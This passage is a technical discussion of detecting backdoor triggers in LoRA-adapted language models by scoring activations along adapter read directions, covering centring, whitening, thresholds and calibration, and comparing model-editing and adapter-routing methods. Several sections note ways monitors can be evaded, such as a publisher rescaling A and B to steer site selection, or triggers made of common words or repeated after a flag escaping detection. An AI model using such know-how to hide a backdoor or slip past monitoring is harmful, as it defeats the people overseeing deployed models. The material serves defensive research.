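The capture fraction ignores the gains and the length of the activation. The cosines between x and the individual v's give more detail, and their squares add up to the capture fraction. Flipping the signs of both v and u leaves the update unchanged, so the sign of each cosine is arbitrary and a threshold on it needs an upper and a lower limit. If two gains are nearly equal, their directions are also close to arbitrary, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate them within the plane they span.

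These quantities can rank the same tokens differently. For example, an update might have gains of 10 and 1. One token's activation has length 10 and dot products of 0.5 and 4 with the two read directions. Another token's activation has length 20 and a dot product of 1 with each direction.

| Quantity | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update's output | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| Output length divided by activation length | 0.64 | 0.50 |
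| Capture fraction | 16.25% | 0.5% |
| Cosine with the top read direction | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The top direction alone is a poor guide to the size of the update's output. *SEQR*, which proposes a method for choosing an adapter from a library for each input, gives a counterexample with two adapters. The first has gains of 2 and 1 and top direction (1, 0), and the second has gains of 3 and 1 and top direction (1, 1)/√2. The input (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 with the first adapter's top direction and 0.71 with the second's, but the second adapter's output is longer, at 2.24 compared with 2. In an experiment with ten adapters, choosing by the top direction picked the adapter with the longest output for only 16 per cent of tokens, against 10 per cent by chance.

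Length may also be less informative than direction. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), another method for choosing adapters, compares the direction of each adapter's output with its typical direction on examples of that adapter's task. On a mixed-task benchmark with LLaMA-2-7B, comparing directions scored 13.3 points higher than using the length of the adapter's activation. But someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples, and can only check whether the direction differs from what is typical on calibration prompts.

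In the one direct comparison for backdoors, Ax was a better signal than BAx, although in theory BAx should be better because it leaves out whatever B cancels. Across 75 adapters, Obidov and colleagues rejected 98.5 per cent of trigger prompts when they monitored the down-projection and 92.3 per cent when they monitored the up-projection, while about 96.6 per cent of clean prompts passed in both cases. They suggest that the up-projection dilutes the signal. Another possible explanation is that ordinary prompts drive the directions with the largest gains, so weighting by gain adds ordinary variation to the score. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Recording both quantities takes little extra compute.

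### What an unrelated subspace would capture

A capture fraction of 8 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing the fraction expected from a subspace unrelated to the prompt. For random r-dimensional subspaces, the average is r/d, where d is the number of inputs (0.39 per cent for r = 16 and d = 4,096). This average holds for any distribution of activations, but the fraction for a particular subspace can be far from it.

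Let P now stand for the matrix that projects onto the read subspace, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over ordinary activations, without subtracting their mean. The squared length of Px is xᵀPx, which equals tr(Pxxᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Its average is tr(PΣ), so the expected capture is

tr(PΣ) / tr(Σ).

Wen and colleagues use the same quantity, in the form tr(AΣAᵀ), for an A with perpendicular unit rows. If activations are equally strong in all directions, the ratio is r/d. Otherwise it can be as large as the share of squared length in the r strongest directions. One can estimate the ratio without building the full matrix Σ by adding up the squared lengths of the read components over many calibration tokens and dividing by the total squared length of the activations. Long activations therefore count for more than they would in an average of capture fractions.

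Language-model activations are much stronger in some directions than others, largely because they share a large mean vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the representations of each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then measured how far these averages lay from their common centre. The typical distance was about 0.8 times the length of the centre vector in GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.3 times at its last layer, and 0.6 to 0.7 times in Gemma-2's deeper layers. These ratios would put roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the averages' squared length in the centre vector. The share for single tokens must be lower, because averaging over contexts removes some of their variation.

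Suppose that 80 per cent of every activation's squared length comes from a shared mean vector, and that the read subspace holds 10 per cent of that vector's squared length. The shared part alone then gives a capture fraction of 8 per cent. If the remaining 20 per cent has no special relation to the subspace, the subspace captures the random average of 0.39 per cent of it, which adds about 0.08 percentage points. Every prompt therefore has a capture fraction of about 8 per cent, twenty times the random average, so the figure can't be used to tell which prompt matters.

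A random 16-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.39 per cent of any fixed vector's squared length, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, so it would rarely overlap the mean vector by 10 per cent. An overlap that large means that training moved A towards the mean vector, or that the recipe initialised A from weights or activations.

Training does seem to move A towards strong directions. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, the row space of A captured more of the activations than at the start for most kinds of site, though the share for one layer's MLP down-projection fell below its starting value. They report only changes relative to the start, measured on the training inputs, so the increase could come from directions common to all text or from ones specific to the task.

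### Centring and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean activation μ, measured on calibration prompts, before projecting. In the same example, suppose an ordinary activation has squared length 100 and a trigger adds 1 unit inside the read subspace, perpendicular to the shared part. The raw capture fraction rises from 8.1 to 9.0 per cent, a change that ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide. After centring, it rises from 0.39 to 5.1 per cent.

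The mean has to come from the same site as the activations because it differs between layers. In GPT-2, its length grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. After centring, a score of zero no longer guarantees that the update is inactive. The update's output splits into ΔWμ, which is the same for every prompt, and ΔW(x − μ), which varies. A centred score measures only the varying part, so an update that adds a large constant vector for every prompt could still score near zero.

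Centring does not always improve the comparison that matters. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied last-token activations for 169 demographic groups, whose mean was 95 per cent as long as a typical single activation. Subtracting the mean raised the overall correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301. But the relevant comparison was between groups of the same type, and the correlation within each of the three types checked fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. For a detector, the practical test is whether centring better separates prompts that differ only in the suspected trigger.

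Individual dimensions with large values cause a related problem because they dominate cosine similarities. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found that the dimension with the highest mean exceeded the next by several orders of magnitude in nearly every layer of a speech model. Centring removes the constant part of such dimensions but leaves their variation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. It notes that researchers have used centring inconsistently and proposes a measure that predicts when centring is necessary.

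Whitening goes further and divides out the ordinary variation in each direction. The simplest version works inside the read subspace. Put the v's in the columns of V, let q = Vᵀ(x − μ), and let C be the average of qqᵀ over calibration tokens. The whitened score is

qᵀC⁻¹q,

which averages r on the calibration tokens. For example, if the ordinary standard deviations along two read directions are 10 and 0.1, a shift of 5 along the first direction is unremarkable, while a shift of 1 along the second is ten standard deviations.

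If ΔW has full rank r, the whitened score is the same whether it is computed from Ax, from BAx or from the dot products with the v's. These differ only by an invertible linear map (BAx has more than r entries, but they depend on r coordinates), and whitening removes the effect of such maps. The publisher therefore can't change the score by factoring the same ΔW differently. Whitening also removes the gains, so a direction with almost no gain counts as much as the strongest one. One should therefore drop negligible directions first and check that a flagged token also has a substantial output.

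Whitening the full activation space before projecting is a different operation. With 4,096 inputs, it requires a matrix of 16.8 million entries and many more calibration tokens, and inverting the smallest variances amplifies any errors in them.

### Random subspaces as a control

Some prompts have unusual activations in most directions, perhaps because they contain code, a rare language or nonsense, and may therefore score highly on any subspace. To check for this, one can replace the read directions with perpendicular random ones, keep the gains, and repeat the whole scoring procedure on the same activations, including any centring or choice of sites. If the real subspace separates trigger prompts from ordinary ones better than each of 100 random subspaces does, that would happen by luck about 1 time in 101. If it separates them no better than the random ones do, the detector is probably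 finding unusual prompts.

Uniformly random subspaces are a weak control when the read subspace overlaps the strong activation directions. A stricter control samples directions from a distribution with covariance Σ, so it is more likely to sample those strong directions too. Another stricter control is the read subspace of an unrelated adapter at the same site, preferably one initialised with a different random seed.

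*Mostly Reading* (2026) gives a way to check whether independently trained adapters behave as if each A had stayed near its random start. If two such adapters receive the same full-matrix gradient G, each update is roughly G times a random projection, and the expected cosine similarity between the updates is about r/d. The paper gives 0.0020 for 4,096 inputs, which corresponds to rank 8. A clearly higher average means that the A matrices have moved towards shared input directions, and uniformly random subspaces are then too weak a control.

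### Which tokens to score

If the update responds directly to a trigger phrase, only the few tokens in that phrase will score high. Their position isn't known in advance, so a detector can take the maximum score over all tokens in the prompt. If 199 tokens in a 200-token prompt score 1 and the other scores 21, the maximum is 21 but the mean is only 1.1.

The mean works better than the maximum when the trigger is a topic that affects the whole text. If each token's score has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary prompts, a rise of 0.3 on every token barely changes the maximum, but it moves the mean of 200 independent tokens by about four standard deviations. The gain is smaller in practice because real tokens are correlated. Obidov and colleagues' detector, LoRAScan, combines the maximum with its ratio to the mean.

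The maximum also grows with the length of the prompt. If one ordinary token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a 100-token prompt raises a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token prompt does so about 9.5 per cent of the time. The calibration prompts therefore need a similar range of lengths to the live ones, or the threshold has to depend on length.

The first token often needs separate treatment. In many language models, its residual stream vector is far longer than those of other tokens and points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Normalisation removes the extra length but keeps the direction. If the read subspace overlaps that direction, the first token may have the highest score on every prompt, and the maximum will not distinguish one prompt from another. At sites that take their input without normalisation, the first token also distorts calibration.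 If one token in 200 has an activation 100 times as long as the others, it accounts for 98 per cent of the total squared length and almost entirely determines Σ.

Another option is to score only the last token of the prompt, since the model predicts the first word of its answer there. This gives one value per site and avoids the effect of prompt length on the maximum. But it can miss an update that acted on the trigger token and affected the last token through attention.

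A detector can catch more triggers if it scores the generated answer as well as the prompt. On one adapter with several triggers, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor flagged 27 per cent of trigger prompts before generation and 67 per cent once it included the answer. Their monitor uses write directions, so these figures may not apply to read scores. A detector that waits for the answer also can't block the prompt before generation starts.

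#### Updates to queries and keys

An update to an MLP layer changes the residual stream at the token it reads, but an update to an attention matrix can change the stream at other tokens. The attention score between a later token t and an earlier token u is, up to a constant, the dot product of a query computed from x_t and a key computed from x_u. If the trigger at token u activates an update to the key matrix, the update changes the attention scores between u and later tokens, so it can change the stream far from the trigger.

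Query updates are harder to monitor. Suppose the last token attends equally to ten tokens, each with an attention score of zero. An update to the query matrix responds to a direction that is present at the last token of every prompt, and adds 4 to the attention score of any token whose key marks it as the trigger. This raises the trigger's attention weight from 10 to 86 per cent when the trigger is present, and changes nothing when it is absent. The update's read component at the last token can be identical in both cases, because the information about the trigger is in the key.

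No threshold at this site can separate the two prompts. The difference appears in later layers, once attention has copied information from the trigger to the last token. One can also look for it directly by comparing the attention weights with and without the query update. A detector that monitors query sites should therefore also monitor some later sites of other kinds.

### Recording with the adapter on or off

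Once one update is active, the base and adapted models can have different activations at every later site. For example, if an early update writes a vector of length 6 along the read direction of a later site, a trigger might give a dot product of 0.1 there in the base model and 6.1 in the adapted model. Recording activations only from the base model would miss this increase.

Adapted activations show what the updates are doing in deployment, and the monitor can collect them during normal use. The adapter's publisher can't influence base activations, and one run of the base model provides the inputs for scoring a library of adapters that share it. Comparing the adapted and base activations at each site helps separate a response to the prompt itself from a response to another update. Both models should process identical text, since differences between their answers would otherwise affect the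 comparison.

One alternative is to run both models and measure how far apart their activations are, without using a subspace. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five backdoored models, with the false-positive rate fixed at 2 per cent. It caught 96 to 97 per cent of trigger prompts on two models but only 12, 20 and 52 per cent on the other three. Their write-direction monitor caught at least 98.7 per cent on all five. The total size of the difference includes every harmless change that fine-tuning made. Foteinopoulou and colleagues compare the outputs of image models patch by patch, which stops a large change in one region from being averaged away but doesn't separate intended effects from drift.

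### Combining sites

Raw scores from different sites are rarely comparable, because sites differ in gain and ordinary variation. The usual remedy is to subtract each site's calibration mean and divide by its standard deviation. *SEQR* reports that, without this step, one adapter in a set sharing a frozen A had the largest average output norm on every dataset, including those the other adapters were trained on. That adapter was trained on DBpedia, a text-classification dataset. Standardising largely fixed the problem. *SEQR* calculates each adapter's mean and standard deviation from that adapter's training data, which the user of an unknown adapter doesn't have, so a detector has to use ordinary prompts instead.

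Averaging over all sites can dilute a signal that appears in only a few. Obidov and colleagues keep the 5 per cent of sites whose scores vary least on clean prompts. This rejected 98.5 per cent of trigger prompts, compared with 81.2 per cent using all sites, 54.9 per cent using a random 5 per cent of sites, and 12.4 per cent using the last layer alone.

Obidov and colleagues choose sites by ranking them on how much their scores vary, which a publisher could exploit to steer the monitor towards uninformative sites. Each site's score is proportional to the size of A, so halving A and doubling B at one site halves the variation of that site's score without changing the model. Standardising the scores removes the factor of two, but they do it after choosing the sites. Ranking sites by variation relative to their mean score would remove the effect of rescaling, though they didn't test that rule.

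### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is the highest score among the calibration prompts. If a new ordinary prompt comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as any calibration prompt to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/n, where n includes the new prompt. Adding the lowest calibration score as a lower limit raises the chance to 2/n. Zhong and Raghunathan extend this to t monitored directions and bound the false-positive rate by roughly 2t/n.

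For a 32-layer model, they monitor 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 in total. With about 45,000 calibration samples, the bound is 5.2 per cent. Measured rates on held-out samples averaged 0.2 to 0.7 per cent, depending on the type of backdoor. The bound is loose partly because one unusual prompt tends to exceed the limits for several directions at once, and partly because their code adds a small margin to each limit. Still, guaranteeing a rate of 0.1 per cent from the bound alone would take 2.3 million calibration samples.

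Calibrating the final score avoids the need for such a bound. One scores each calibration prompt exactly as in deployment, including every maximum over tokens, sites and directions, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the results. This threshold accounts for the number of comparisons, but adding uninformative directions still raises it and makes triggers harder to detect. For independent, normally distributed scores, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand needs a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations with one direction and about 4.8 with a thousand.

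Small calibration sets make extreme percentiles unreliable. Obidov and colleagues used 40 clean prompts and set the threshold at the median plus 4.45 times the median absolute deviation. For normally distributed scores, this should flag about one clean prompt in a thousand, but in their tests it flagged 34. The gap could arise because scores built from maxima often have long upper tails, or because the same 40 prompts were also used for choosing sites and for standardisation. The test set may also have contained a different mix of clean prompts.

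A separate set of clean prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the false-alarm rate. If none of n such prompts raises an alarm, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so about 3,000 prompts without a false alarm are needed to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high for a rare trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one.

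All of this assumes that live traffic resembles the calibration prompts. On one of Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored models, the same monitor had false-positive rates of 0.39 per cent on exam questions, 0.78 per cent on held-out calibration data and 1.30 per cent on prompts from another chat dataset. They also tested BEAT, an existing detector whose developers had measured false positives on 100 short prompts. On a more varied mix of prompts, with the threshold set for 2 per cent false positives, BEAT caught between 0.3 and 32 per cent of triggers on the five models. The mix included instructions and attempts to bypass safety training that scored much like triggers on BEAT's test.

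Triggers in the calibration data cause the opposite error, because they make the triggered response look normal. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged only 27 per cent of trigger prompts before generation on an adapter whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are both common in chat data. With an adapter retrained on rare strings, they flagged 53 per cent. The rate after generation rose from 67 to 70 per cent, so common trigger words explain only part of the misses. Their monitor also widens its normal range after each flag, so a second use of the same trigger may go unflagged. A security monitor should keep flagged prompts out of its calibration data until someone has reviewed them.

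User and assistant tokens may need separate limits too, as Zhong and Raghunathan found. The same applies to any other grouping that changes ordinary scores, such as by language or by whether there is a system prompt, provided each group has enough calibration prompts.

### Failure signs and likely causes

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every prompt has the same high capture fraction | The read subspace overlaps the shared mean vector | Compare with tr(PΣ)/tr(Σ), then centre |
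| The first token has the highest score on most prompts | Very large activations in a fixed direction at that position | Exclude that token from scoring and calibration |
| Random subspaces separate the prompts equally well | The score responds to unusual text in general | Use ordinary prompts that resemble the trigger prompts |
| Scores change when one refactors A and B | The score uses the raw length of Ax | Use BAx, an orthonormal basis or a whitened score |
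| High capture fraction but little change in the layer's output | The activation lies along directions with small gains | Weight directions by gain and compare with Wx |
| Centred scores are low but the model behaves differently on every prompt | An always-on update adds a nearly constant vector | Measure ΔWμ separately |
| Long prompts cause most false alarms | The maximum covers more tokens | Calibrate separately by length |
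| A query site scores the same with and without the trigger | The information about the trigger is in the keys | Compare attention weights and monitor later sites |
| A late site scores highly only with the adapter on | The site responds to an earlier update's output | Switch off earlier updates one at a time |
| False alarms are more common in live use than in calibration | Too few calibration prompts, or different traffic | Test on fresh prompts from live use |
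| A known trigger scores within the normal range | The calibration data contains the trigger, or the range widened after a flag | Remove the trigger prompts and recalibrate |

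## Checking the score where the intended inputs are known: model edits and adapter libraries

When a read score misses a hidden trigger, the score may be flawed, or the trigger may never have reached the monitored sites. These explanations are easier to tell apart when the update's intended inputs are known. A model edit rewrites one stored fact, so its update should respond to that fact's subject. An adapter library holds many adapters for the same base model, each trained on a known task, and each should respond most to inputs from its own task. If read directions cannot pick out these inputs, there is little reason to expect them to pick out a hidden trigger.

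### The read direction of a ROME edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle by adding a rank-one update to the last MLP matrix of one middle layer. The input to this matrix at the last token of the subject's name identifies the subject. This input varies with the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 short random prefixes to get a vector k\*. An optimiser then finds an output y\* that would make the model predict "Paris" if the matrix produced it from k\*.

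The update must satisfy ΔWk\* = y\* − Wk\*. Many updates do, and ROME uses the one that disturbs ordinary inputs least. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over ordinary activations k at this site, the same kind of second-moment matrix that gave the baseline for capture fractions. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The average squared length of the update's output on ordinary activations is tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ). Minimising half of this quantity under the constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

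ΔW C = Λk\*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The constraint then fixes Λ as (y\* − Wk\*)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Meng and colleagues reach the same update by treating W as a memory that stores many input-output pairs with the least squared error. The read direction is C⁻¹k\*, and the output on any activation k is

ΔWk = f(k)(y\* − Wk\*), where f(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

f(k) is a read score that equals 1 for the edited subject. A value of 0.3 means that the edit shifts the layer's output by 30 per cent of the shift it produces for that subject.

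Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the components along directions in which ordinary activations are strong. For example, suppose activations have two entries, with typical sizes of 10 and 1, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If k\* = (10, 3), then C⁻¹k\* = (0.1, 3) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 10. The table compares the read direction C⁻¹k\* with the simpler choice, k\*.

| Activation | f when the update reads C⁻¹k\* | f when the update reads k\* |
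|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (10, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, (10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary, (10, −1) | −0.20 | 0.89 |
| Similar subject, (10, 2) | 0.70 | 0.97 |

An update whose input direction is k\* applies most of the edit to every activation, because most of the subject's activation is shared with the others. ROME's update has little effect on the two ordinary activations, but another subject with the same unusual component still receives most of the edit.

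The capture fraction can be low even for the intended input. In this example it is 10 per cent for the edited subject and 0.1 per cent for (10, 0). The fraction for the edited subject is low because most of its activation lies along the common direction, which contributes almost nothing to the update's output.

Real layers allow much greater selectivity than the example. The root-mean-square value of f over ordinary activations is 1/√(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), which is 0.32 in the example. For ordinary activations x with d entries, xᵀC⁻¹x averages d. This matrix has 6,400 inputs in GPT-2 XL, so if k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* equalled that average, the root-mean-square f would be 1/80, or about 0.013. The true figure is probably higher, because averaging over prefixes to get k\* removes part of what makes a single activation unusual.

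### Spill-over and paraphrases

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert. Each record includes paraphrases of the edited statement and prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should leave the Louvre there. An edit succeeds on the edited statement or a paraphrase if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. It succeeds on a neighbour prompt if the old answer remains more probable.

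| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
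| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

ROME's spill-over is small, at 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J, but control prompts about unrelated facts can miss it. On another benchmark, which checks a randomly chosen unrelated fact, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 24.2 per cent both before and after editing. Meng and colleagues consider that test insensitive because spill-over is most likely on related subjects, whose activations lie close to k\*. Similarly, testing a detector only on random ordinary prompts may miss a much higher false-alarm rate on prompts that resemble the trigger.

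The fine-tuning baseline trained one layer with Adam until the model gave the new answer. On GPT-J, the old answer then stayed more likely than the new one on only about a tenth of neighbour prompts. An update that reads mostly what subjects have in common would be expected to do this, though the outputs it learned also differ from ROME's. Limiting how far each weight could move preserved the old answers on neighbour prompts, but the edit then failed on about half the paraphrases. ROME is selective because of how Meng and colleagues construct its update, so gradient descent may not find a similarly selective read direction.

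These tests measure answers, not f. When a paraphrase fails, f may have been low, or later layers may not have turned the update's output into the new answer. The update can also respond to prompts that don't ask about the edited fact, because k\* encodes the subject and not the question. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine when the prompt was about a favourite scientist. A question about his birthplace would give a similar f at his name, although the correct answer has not changed. So even for an update built to respond to one subject, a high read score shows that the subject is present, but whether the answer changes depends on the rest of the prompt.

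### Null-space edits and side memories

ROME limits the average disturbance to ordinary inputs. *AlphaEdit* confines each edit to the null space of the inputs that it should preserve. Let N be the projection onto the directions that the preserved activations do not use. The smallest update that stays within those directions and satisfies the edit is

ΔW = (y\* − Wk\*)(Nk\*)ᵀ/(k\*ᵀNk\*).

Its read direction is Nk\*. In the two-entry example, if every preserved activation lies on the first axis, f(k) is the second entry divided by 3. The activation (10, 0) now gives exactly zero, but the similar subject at (10, 2) still receives 67 per cent of the edit, compared with 70 per cent under ROME. The projection protects only inputs in the preserved directions, so the edit can still affect a neighbour outside the preserved set.

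An edit becomes dangerous when its subject barely differs from the preserved inputs, because it then needs a very large gain, which amplifies any error in the estimated null space. For example, if k\* were (10, 0.1), f(k) would be ten times the second entry, so an ordinary activation with a second entry of 1 would receive ten times the intended change.

*WISE* (2024) addresses models that receive many edits over time. It argues that editing methods can hardly achieve reliability, generalisation and locality together. Broadly, these terms mean that edits work, extend to rephrased prompts and leave responses to unrelated prompts unchanged. The paper's method combines a side memory with model merging.

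A side memory needs a rule for when to use it, and one candidate is the length of the update's output. An editor could train the update so that this length exceeds a threshold on edited prompts and stays below it on unrelated ones, then use the side memory only above the threshold. This absolute threshold on a read score could work because training would have created a gap between edited and unrelated prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only correct answers, so it does not directly encourage such a gap.

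### Choosing adapters by their top read direction

An adapter library needs a similar rule, called a router, to decide which adapters to apply. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, propose one called Arrow, which works directly from the weights:

1. For each adapter and layer, compute the top right singular vector v of ΔW.
2. For each token, take the absolute value of v·h for every adapter at that layer.
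3. Keep the four adapters with the highest values.
4. Turn those values into weights with a softmax and combine the four adapters accordingly.

Among all inputs of length one, v gives the longest output from the update, which is why it is used. Ostapenko and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on 256 tasks for Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) and for Mistral 7B. They also built a smaller library by grouping similar tasks into ten clusters and training one adapter per cluster. The table compares Arrow with uniform routing, which averages every adapter in the library whatever the input. It reports average accuracy for the reasoning and coding tests, and a measure of word overlap with reference answers for the other tests.

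| Library and test tasks | Uniform | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 256 adapters, ten reasoning and coding tasks | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, 256 adapters, same tasks | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| Phi-2, ten cluster adapters, same tasks | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral, ten cluster adapters, same tasks | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-2, 256 adapters, twelve other tasks | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Mistral, 256 adapters, same twelve tasks | 36.4 | 46.9 |
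| Phi-2, ten cluster adapters, same twelve tasks | 44.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral, ten cluster adapters, same twelve tasks | 50.6 | 45.9 |

With the 256 Phi-2 adapters, Arrow gained 1.8 points on the reasoning and coding tasks, twice as much as two routers that use training data. One was a classifier trained to recognise the task from the text, and the other compared each activation with the average activation on each adapter's training examples. This is a good result for a method that uses only weights. But no adapter in the library was trained on these test tasks, so there is no correct choice, and the scores only measure whether the chosen adapters were useful.

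Held-out examples from the 256 training tasks are a better test of whether the read direction marks a domain. On these examples, Arrow almost matched an oracle that always applied the right adapter. It could have done so without identifying the exact task each time, because the library includes many variants of the same dataset, and an adapter for one variant may do nearly as well on another.

With the ten cluster adapters, Arrow did worse than uniform averaging in three of the four comparisons, by as much as 7.7 points. It may have picked the wrong adapters, or using four adapters may have been worse than averaging all ten.

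Ostapenko and colleagues also tried to check the underlying assumption directly. For each of 5,000 examples, they divided the output length of the example's own adapter by that of a randomly chosen adapter at each layer, then averaged the ratios across layers. An average above 1 would support Arrow, but they report only that it was positive for every example, which is true of any ratio of lengths. Even an average above 1 would be weak evidence, because ratios of 2 at one layer and 0.5 at another average 1.25 although neither adapter has an overall advantage. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this problem.

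### Using more of the read subspace

Arrow uses only the top read direction. In *SpectR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) expected this to matter more at higher ranks, where the top direction accounts for less of the update. Their method scores an adapter by the length of the activation's projection onto the whole read subspace, weighting every direction equally.

They trained rank-8 adapters on nine datasets for each of four language models, then counted how often a router chose the adapter trained on a token's dataset. Each range below spans the four models' averages.

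| Measure | Chance | Arrow | SpectR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right adapter among the four chosen | 44.4% | 48.3–49.9% | 52.2–55.2% |
| Right adapter has the highest score | 11.1% | 14.9–16.5% | 18.3–21.1% |

Both methods do only slightly better than chance. Perfect accuracy isn't a reasonable target, since a word like "the" carries little information about the dataset. If the A matrices are mostly random, the projection length would also be a weak signal.

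SpectR's results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. It included the right adapter for 70 to 75 per cent of tokens from DBpedia. For CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, the figure was 30 to 42 per cent, which is below chance on all four models. For MRPC, a paraphrase test, it was 27 to 30 per cent on three models and 47 per cent on the fourth. Fleshman and Van Durme attribute the low figures to similarity between tasks, because the adapters for CoLA and MRPC are among the three most similar to the rest.

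Another possible explanation is that some adapters score high or low on every input. A router that chose only among four of the nine adapters, and was right for every token from their datasets, would still average 44.4 per cent. So SpectR's average shows that its choices depend on the input, but its high accuracy on DBpedia could partly reflect a read subspace that captures a lot of every activation. Counting how often the DBpedia adapter is chosen on other datasets would test this. If some adapters do have this advantage, combining choices over many tokens would reduce random errors but make these systematic ones worse.

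Fleshman and Van Durme also report that the right adapter's score gets closer to the highest score as rank increases. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the same thing happens with random subspaces, whose projection lengths become more alike at higher ranks. With nine independent random subspaces, each one's score would average a little over 0.4 of the highest at rank 1 and almost 0.9 at rank 64.

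Better routing led to small gains in task performance. SpectR's average score was 0.3 to 1.6 points higher than uniform routing's, measured as a percentage of what the correct adapter achieves alone, and Arrow did worse than the base model on Gemma-2B. These weak results are partly due to how the experiments combine adapters, which is to average the down-projections' outputs and the up-projections separately, then multiply the two averages. With four adapters, this produces sixteen equally weighted terms, and in twelve of them one adapter's up-projection acts on another's down-projected input. The scores therefore understate what a correctly chosen adapter could do.

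*Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* (2026) describes MASS, which also routes by projection and is meant for tasks that each have their own classifier, such as image classification. MASS first merges several fine-tuned models into one and runs the input through it. At one preselected layer, it measures how much of the activation lies outside each task's read subspace. The squared lengths of this residual and the activation's read component add up to the activation's squared length, so the task with the smallest residual also has the longest read component. MASS keeps the tasks that pass a threshold, up to a maximum number, and the classifier with the highest output score makes the final prediction.

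According to *Model Merging* (2026), this recovers nearly the full accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models without any training or data for the router. The projection alone may identify the task less reliably, because the classifiers can correct a poor ranking among the tasks that MASS keeps. If training updated the models' whole matrices, their read directions may also reflect the training inputs better than those of a LoRA adapter. Using a single layer may limit the method, and *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* combines evidence from several layers.

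*Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) argues that ranking directions by singular value alone ignores which inputs actually occur, and instead proposes decomposing the update based on its output features. For a detector, this would mean ranking directions by how much output they produce on real activations, but the important direction could still rank low if the sample doesn't contain the trigger.

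### How quiet adapters are outside their domain

LoRAtorio, the image-generation method of Foteinopoulou and colleagues, assumes that adapters usually have little effect on unrelated inputs. Ranking adapters does not require any of them to behave this way.

LoRAtorio tests this assumption using the model's final output. An image generator of this kind starts from noise and repeatedly predicts what noise to remove. LoRAtorio compares the adapted model's prediction with the base model's, patch by patch, and gives more weight to adapters whose predictions differ more. The comparison therefore covers the combined effect of every insertion site and all later layers, and does not measure read components.

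Predictions stay closer to the base model's on prompts outside an adapter's domain, but further experiments show that adapters can still be far from inactive. Foteinopoulou and colleagues used 100 random seeds to estimate how far each adapter shifted the distribution of predictions when there was no text prompt. Measured by a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the shift was 9 and 21 for two background adapters and about 35 for each of three character adapters. Adapters can evidently differ a great deal in how much they change predictions when the prompt contains nothing relevant to them.

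They also compared two deliberately faulty adapters with five normal ones. Under their own trigger words, the normal adapters changed the noise prediction by 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. An adapter that had memorised a single image changed it by 5.0 per cent. The largest change, 8.2 per cent, came from an adapter trained on one concept but registered under another concept's trigger. The prompt was for something it had not learned, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an adapter has little effect outside its domain. Without a separate filter, LoRAtorio gave a faulty adapter the largest share of the weight on 17 per cent of prompts, and more than an equal share on 83 per cent.

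The range among the normal adapters is also a problem for a fixed threshold. To catch the weakest adapter on its own trigger, the threshold must be below 0.8 per cent, while the strongest adapter changes the prediction by nearly three times as much as the weakest. Whether a threshold that low would avoid false positives depends on how much each adapter changes the prediction on unrelated prompts.

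### Ranking several adapters and thresholding one

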